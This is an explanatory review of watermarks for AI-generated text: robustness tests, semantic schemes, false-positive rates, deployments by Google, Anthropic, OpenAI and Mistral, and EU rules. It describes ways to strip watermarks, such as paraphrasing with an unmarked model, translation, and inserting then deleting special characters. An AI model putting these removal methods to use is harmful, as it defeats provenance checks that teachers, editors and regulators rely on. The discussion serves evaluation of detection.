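Text length explains part of the variation in detection rates. Li and colleagues found that, at a false-positive rate of 5%, AliMark detected 67% of 12-sentence texts after the GPT-3.5 rewrite but only 29% of 4-sentence texts.

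Robustness also depends on the strength of the watermark. Mansouri and colleagues used δ = 1.5, which multiplies a green token's odds by 4.5, while Arabi and colleagues used a bias of 5, which multiplies them by 148. The larger bias helps to explain how Arabi and colleagues' watermarks survived heavy deletion in only 128 tokens, but it also made the text more repetitive. With the fixed green list, 62% of the texts from Dream-7B degenerated into repetition, compared with 31% with TANGO and 20% without a watermark. The fixed list is also robust because it has no window for an edit to break, but outsiders can work out the list from word frequencies.

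Paraphrasers differ at least as much as watermarks do. Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to avoid the original wording as far as possible and allowed it to split and merge sentences, while Schäfer and colleagues only asked GPT-4o-mini to keep the meaning and tone. In the tests by Mansouri and colleagues, the usual z-test had an AUC of 0.74 after one paraphrase by Mistral-7B but 0.57 after one by Gemma-7B. The first paraphrase caused most of the drop in detection. Seven more lowered the detection rate only from 42% to 24%, probably because names and stock phrases stay the same in every round.

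Detection also depends on the translation software. Han and colleagues watermarked texts with a hybrid of SynthID-Text and a semantic watermark, then translated them into Chinese and back. They detected 68% of the texts after translation by a small open model and 92% after Google Translate, at false-positive rates of 7% and 6%. They suggest that poorer translation distorts the watermark more.

In the synonym test, which aimed to replace 70% of the words, 82% of SynthID-Text's texts were still detected at a false-positive rate of 3.5%. This is surprisingly high, because replacing 70% of the tokens at random would leave intact only 0.2% of the five-token sequences that SynthID-Text relies on. The test probably changed far fewer words than its target, because a language model chose each replacement by guessing the hidden word from its context, and the most likely guess is often the original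 word.

Thresholds may be the least visible source of disagreement between studies. Han and colleagues chose a new threshold for each test, the one with the best F1 score, which combines missed texts and false accusations. When marked passages were placed in human text ten times as long, the detector caught 99.5% of the mixed documents but also flagged 53% of the unmarked texts. The test may still understate how well the detector can handle mixed documents. The detector's score is an average over all tokens, and the unmarked texts apparently had only 200 tokens, so their scores would have varied more than those of unmarked texts as long as the mixed documents.

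Li and colleagues set their thresholds on 500 human texts, so the 1% threshold depends on the five highest-scoring texts. On unedited text from Qwen3-1.7B, SynthID-Text's detection rate was 45% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 96% at 5%. A few unusual human texts probably account for most of that gap.

The choice of human texts can distort the results further. The semantic watermark SIR detected 63% of paraphrased texts in Schäfer and colleagues' test, but 0.2% after the GPT-3.5 rewrite in Li and colleagues' test. Its AUC in the second test was 0.33, whereas completely erasing a watermark should give 0.5, so the human texts must have scored higher than the paraphrases for some reason other than the watermark. The zeros in the table for the older schemes may be too low for the same reason.

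A better detector can recover some of the loss without changing the watermark. Mansouri and colleagues trained a detector that paraphrases the text several more times and measures how much the z-score of each stretch changes. This doubled the detection rate after one paraphrase. As with other learned scores, its false-positive rate can't be calculated. When trained on books, the detector had an AUC of 0.96 on paraphrased text from other books and 0.89 on paraphrased news articles.

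### Semantic watermarks

A semantic watermark depends on what the text means, so a paraphrase should leave more of it in place. These watermarks usually use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

The dual-embedding watermark computes one vector for the last three tokens and one for each of the 32 most likely next tokens. It transforms these vectors with secret random matrices and compares them. The more closely a candidate's vector aligns with the context vector, the more the scheme adds to that candidate's logit. It subtracts from the logits of candidates whose vectors point away from the context vector. Synonyms have similar vectors and get similar adjustments, so replacing a word with a synonym often preserves part of the signal.

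AliMark has the model write 64 candidates for each new sentence. It converts each candidate's vector into eight bits and keeps the sentence whose bits best match the next eight in a secret sequence. The detector recovers the bits and aligns them with the secret sequence, allowing for missing or added sentences. It also tries splitting each sentence and merging neighbouring ones. Earlier sentence-level schemes derived each sentence's pattern from the sentence before, so a paraphraser that split one sentence could also spoil the signal in the next.

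The dual-embedding scheme's advantage is clearest after translation into German, when it detected about half of the texts and the older schemes detected almost none. Its advantage after paraphrasing is less certain. SynthID-Text did slightly better than the weaker dual-embedding setting, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Semantic watermarks do not necessarily survive translation either. One called ATW had the highest detection rate after paraphrasing, 65%, but detected only 1% of texts after translation into German.

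Semantic watermarks usually reduce text quality. Schäfer and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare watermarked and unmarked texts from the same model. The unmarked texts won more often, by 11 percentage points with the stronger dual-embedding setting and 5 points with the weaker one. With SynthID-Text, the difference was close to zero.

They also need more computation. Generation took 27% longer with the dual-embedding watermark than with no watermark, 12% longer with SynthID-Text and 15 times as long with k-SemStamp, a sentence-level scheme. Li and colleagues reduce AliMark's computation by sharing it among the candidates. Generating 8 candidates instead of 64 would reduce it too, but detection after the GPT-3.5 rewrite then fell from 67% to 30%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

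The false-positive rate is also harder to guarantee. Human writers put related words near one another, which can resemble the pattern of a watermark based on meaning. When Arabi and colleagues grouped tokens by similarity of meaning in an early version of TANGO, the detector flagged 60% of unmarked texts with two groups and 30.5% with three. They fixed this by grouping the tokens differently but still recommend setting the threshold on unmarked text for each new model. Schäfer and colleagues set their thresholds on unmarked English text and applied them to German and French. They warn that the false-positive rate in those languages may not be 1%, so the detection rate at a true 1% false-positive rate could be higher or lower than the table shows.

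### Ordinary editing and deliberate removal

Zhang, Barak and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently determined attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already conceded that motivated people can break watermarks. They argued that watermarks are still useful because text would stay detectable unless someone actively tried to remove the watermark, and most people don't try.

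That argument holds for light editing by hand. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, the green list keeps 81% of its z-score and SynthID-Text keeps 59%, so the detector needs about 1.5 times as much text for the green list and 2.9 times as much for SynthID-Text. The argument is weaker for people who have a second model polish their text or translate it for a colleague. They are not trying to hide anything either, but when Schäfer and colleagues tested requests of this kind, the detector missed more than half of the paraphrased SynthID-Text samples and nearly all of the translated ones.

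## What is known about watermarks in use

Researchers ran the tests described so far on open models, with keys they chose themselves. They cannot repeat these tests on a commercial chatbot without the company's key, so nearly everything known about watermarks in real products comes from the companies that run them.

### The prototype OpenAI kept back

Aaronson worked out the Gumbel watermark in autumn 2022, and Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it at OpenAI. According to Aaronson, the company's leaders decided against using it mainly because customers might dislike it and switch to a chatbot without a watermark. In August 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a tool for catching students who cheat with ChatGPT and had not released it. According to the article, as quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI commissioned a survey in April 2023 in which people worldwide supported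 an AI detection tool by four to one.

OpenAI responded by revising an older blog post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024). The revised post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), calls the watermark "highly accurate" but gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. OpenAI also wrote that the watermark withstood "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but was weaker against translation and rewording by another model. Most researchers would call rewording by another model paraphrasing too, so by "localized tampering" OpenAI probably meant small changes to individual sentences.

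The post also describes a way to remove the watermark without rewording the text. The user asks the model to put a special character between words and then deletes those characters. Deleting them changes the seeds that the detector computes, so the text scores about the same as unmarked text.

OpenAI also worried that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false positives if people tested enough text, and that a watermark could stigmatize non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT as a writing aid. The stigma would remain a problem even if the detector never made a mistake.

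### Google's experiment with Gemini

Google has deployed a watermark, SynthID-Text, which Aaronson writes is in all of its Gemini text models. Dathathri and colleagues tested it by having a watermarked model answer some of Gemini's users. Across nearly 20 million responses, they found no statistically significant difference between the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side noticed no difference in quality.

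The experiment with 20 million responses provides evidence about quality, but it did not measure how many of those responses a detector would have recognized or how many human texts it would have flagged. Google's published detection rates come from tests on much smaller open models.

In August 2026, Aaronson described access to Google's text detector as heavily restricted. This made the detector of little use to his academic colleagues, who kept asking him how to check their students' work. He mostly refers them to Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for typical features of AI prose and needs no watermark key. Researchers can run the published SynthID-Text algorithm with their own keys, but this doesn't let them recognize text from Gemini.

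### What the EU asks for

The European Union's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated text machine-detectable since 2 August 2026. To help them comply, the European Commission issued a Code of Practice in June that it describes as voluntary (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Anthropic says the code has about 190 signatories.

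According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, signatories to the Code must make their marks and detectors effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. A robust mark should survive ordinary processing and deliberate attempts to remove it. Signatories must also forbid removal in their terms of use and give users, researchers and other interested parties a way to test for the mark. Testing is usually free, although smaller companies may charge if it is expensive to run. Tools that recognize AI text after the mark is gone remain optional because they are considered too immature under the Code.

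Slaughter and May's summary mentions no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate, so the strictness of the robustness requirement depends largely on the meaning of the phrase about technical feasibility. Read literally, the requirement would rule out SynthID-Text, since detectors found fewer than half of its machine-paraphrased texts in the tests at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Claude since August 2026

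Anthropic announced its version of SynthID-Text on 14 August 2026, initially for future models. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. The watermark applies worldwide, in Anthropic's own products and through its cloud partners. Anthropic explains that it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

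The exception is text from six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5), which may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top_p or top_k. These settings control how freely the software picks less likely tokens, and they can leave a watermark little randomness to use. At a temperature of zero, for example, the software always takes the most likely token, so there is no random draw for the watermark to replace.

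Anthropic also warns that the watermark is weak in short or factual passages. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of an essay, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and the corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word.

Anthropic and Aaronson disagree about watermarking computer code. Anthropic expects the watermark to appear mostly in places such as comments and to have a negligible effect on the code itself. In a comment under his own post, Aaronson wrote that most code should have plenty of entropy, since programmers can choose variable names and spacing and can write either a+b or b+a. Meta's researchers detected at most 4% of rewritten Python functions at ordinary settings, which supports Anthropic's view for short pieces of code. Aaronson may still be right about long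 programs, where many small choices add up.

As of early December 2026, Claude's watermark detector was in private preview. Anthropic accepts applications from public authorities such as regulators and the police, journalists and fact-checkers, independent researchers, and educational institutions and civil society groups in the EU. Some businesses that must check their own Claude output can also apply. Anyone can use Anthropic's free Content Checker, but it reads signed metadata in files and can't test a pasted paragraph. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, complained that most people have no way to test for the mark, as Aaronson's colleagues had complained about Google.

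Anthropic has published no detection rate or false-positive rate for Claude's watermark, and no independent test of it is known. The laboratory results for SynthID-Text are only a rough guide to its performance, because Anthropic uses "a version of" the scheme, and its window length, number of tournament rounds and detection threshold could differ from those researchers have tested.

### OpenAI's textGrain

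OpenAI returned to text watermarks because of the EU rules. In July 2026, it promised in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* to extend its image and audio marking to text. On 5 October, it announced a new watermark, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, but called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

According to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026), OpenAI planned to add the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere could switch it on for selected models, but it would be off by default. Researchers and expert organizations could apply to use the detector, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. The public verification tool described in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*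 (2026) covers images and audio. OpenAI kept the text detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or give false positives.

Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain technical paper, explained the method in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). If the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold", half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over keys is still 50%, so the watermark is non-distortionary. With any one key, the software still draws the word at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

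A budget limits how much of the model's randomness, measured as entropy, the watermark may use. If the watermark shifts an even choice between two words to 70–30, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.88 bits, so the watermark uses 0.12 bits. A Gumbel watermark uses the whole bit, because the key and the context determine the word. A larger budget gives a stronger signal but less varied answers.

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has published detection rates for the watermark in its own products. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Rijo writes that the rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Even for psychology, the rates are lower than in ETH Zurich's test, where SynthID-Text was detectable in at least 95% of English answers of 200 to 300 tokens. OpenAI wrote that textGrain matched or outperformed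 the other methods it had tried, including SynthID, but the documents Rijo examined contain no figures for that comparison.

OpenAI also replaced words with synonyms in 400-token texts. The losses are close to what the formula for random edits predicts for a watermark with a two-token window, if all texts have the same entropy and each word is one token:

| Words replaced | Detected by OpenAI | Predicted, two-token window | Predicted, four-token window |
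|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% (starting point) | 92% (starting point) |
| 10% | 66% | 65% | 45% |
| 25% | 17% | 22% | 7% |

The last column suggests that the detection rate of a watermark with SynthID-Text's window would fall even more if it started at the same level. Real edits are usually less scattered than the edits in this test, so they do less damage.

The French company Mistral published its own scheme on 2 December 2026. *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a Gumbel watermark with several hidden sets of keys, which keep the answers varied, and a detector that calculates p-values without learning from examples. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That false-positive rate is a tenth of OpenAI's, but a fair comparison would need texts of the same length and kind.

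### What a result proves

A positive result is evidence that the model chose some of the words. Anthropic notes that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarize, so the ideas and even the original text may come from someone else. Others may also have changed the text after Claude processed it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warns in its alert *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that a detector could flag a mostly human passage because of AI-assisted editing. A teacher also can't tell from the score what share of an essay the model wrote, because a short passage written entirely by a model and a long essay with a few generated paragraphs can have the same z-score. Li told 樊 that a watermark should serve only as a lead for further checks.

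Anthropic describes its test as giving the likelihood that Claude partly wrote a text. A p-value alone can't provide this, because the likelihood also depends on what share of the tested texts come from Claude. Watermarks can also be forged. Outsiders can learn to imitate some of them from a large sample of marked text, although *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, found SynthID-Text hard to forge.

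A negative result is much weaker evidence of where a text came from than a positive one. The text may be too short for reliable detection, or someone may have edited it heavily. It may also come from a model without a watermark, or from another company's model with a different key.

According to OpenAI's figures, editing makes the detector's results much less informative. Suppose an editor tests 1,000 articles of 400 tokens, 100 of which carry the watermark. If nobody has edited them, the detector flags 92 of the 100 and about 9 of the other 900. Fewer than 1% of the articles that pass are watermarked, so a pass is good evidence that ChatGPT with its watermark on did not write the article. If the writers have replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms, the detector flags only 17 of the 100, and 8.5% of the articles that pass are watermarked. That share was 10% before the test, so the editor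 learns almost nothing from a pass. A positive result is also less reliable, because about a third of the 26 flagged articles have no watermark.

A writer whose text is wrongly flagged as watermarked has little chance of disproving it. ArentFox Schiff points out that only the company with the key can run the test, so nobody else can confirm the result.

### Whether a removable watermark is useful

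The software engineer Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that anyone can remove a watermark by having a fairly weak unmarked model paraphrase the text. The paraphrasing tests support this. Goedecke also argues that a free public detector would help people evade it, because they could keep changing a text until the result came back negative. This is a problem for the EU Code, which calls for both robust marks and accessible detectors.

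Another of Goedecke's arguments is weaker, because it assumes that a watermark's method has to stay secret, when only the key does. The AI Act calls for interoperable marks, and Goedecke thinks companies would have to publish their methods to comply. Google has already published its algorithm, and Gemini's watermark still works as before. Sharing keys would be riskier, but according to Slaughter and May, interoperability requirements for anything other than signed metadata have yet to be developed.

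Aaronson agrees that watermarks are easy to remove, for example by translating the text, paraphrasing it with an open model, or using a version of the special-character trick with emojis. He still endorses *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good*, a post in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects watermarks to do more good than harm. Their main premise is that a watermark need not make the text worse, because the model already chooses at random among a vast number of about equally good answers. If so, even a watermark that catches only careless users could be worth having.

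The two sides therefore agree on the technical facts and disagree about how many people will remove the mark. Cheats can remove it easily. Many other people will paste an answer into an email or essay unchanged, and Aaronson and Mowshowitz's case is strongest for them. It is weaker for people who habitually reword text, as OpenAI's synonym test shows. Even if a watermark doesn't affect the quality of the text, it can do harm through false accusations. The extent of that harm depends on error rates that Google and Anthropic have not published for their products.

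Legislation has eased the commercial worry that kept OpenAI from using Aaronson's scheme, because a company loses fewer customers by marking its text if every large provider in the EU has to do the same. Aaronson had hoped that California would impose the same duty, but the state's law covers only audiovisual content. OpenAI has not made textGrain a global default, so the text a student in California gets from ChatGPT has no watermark.
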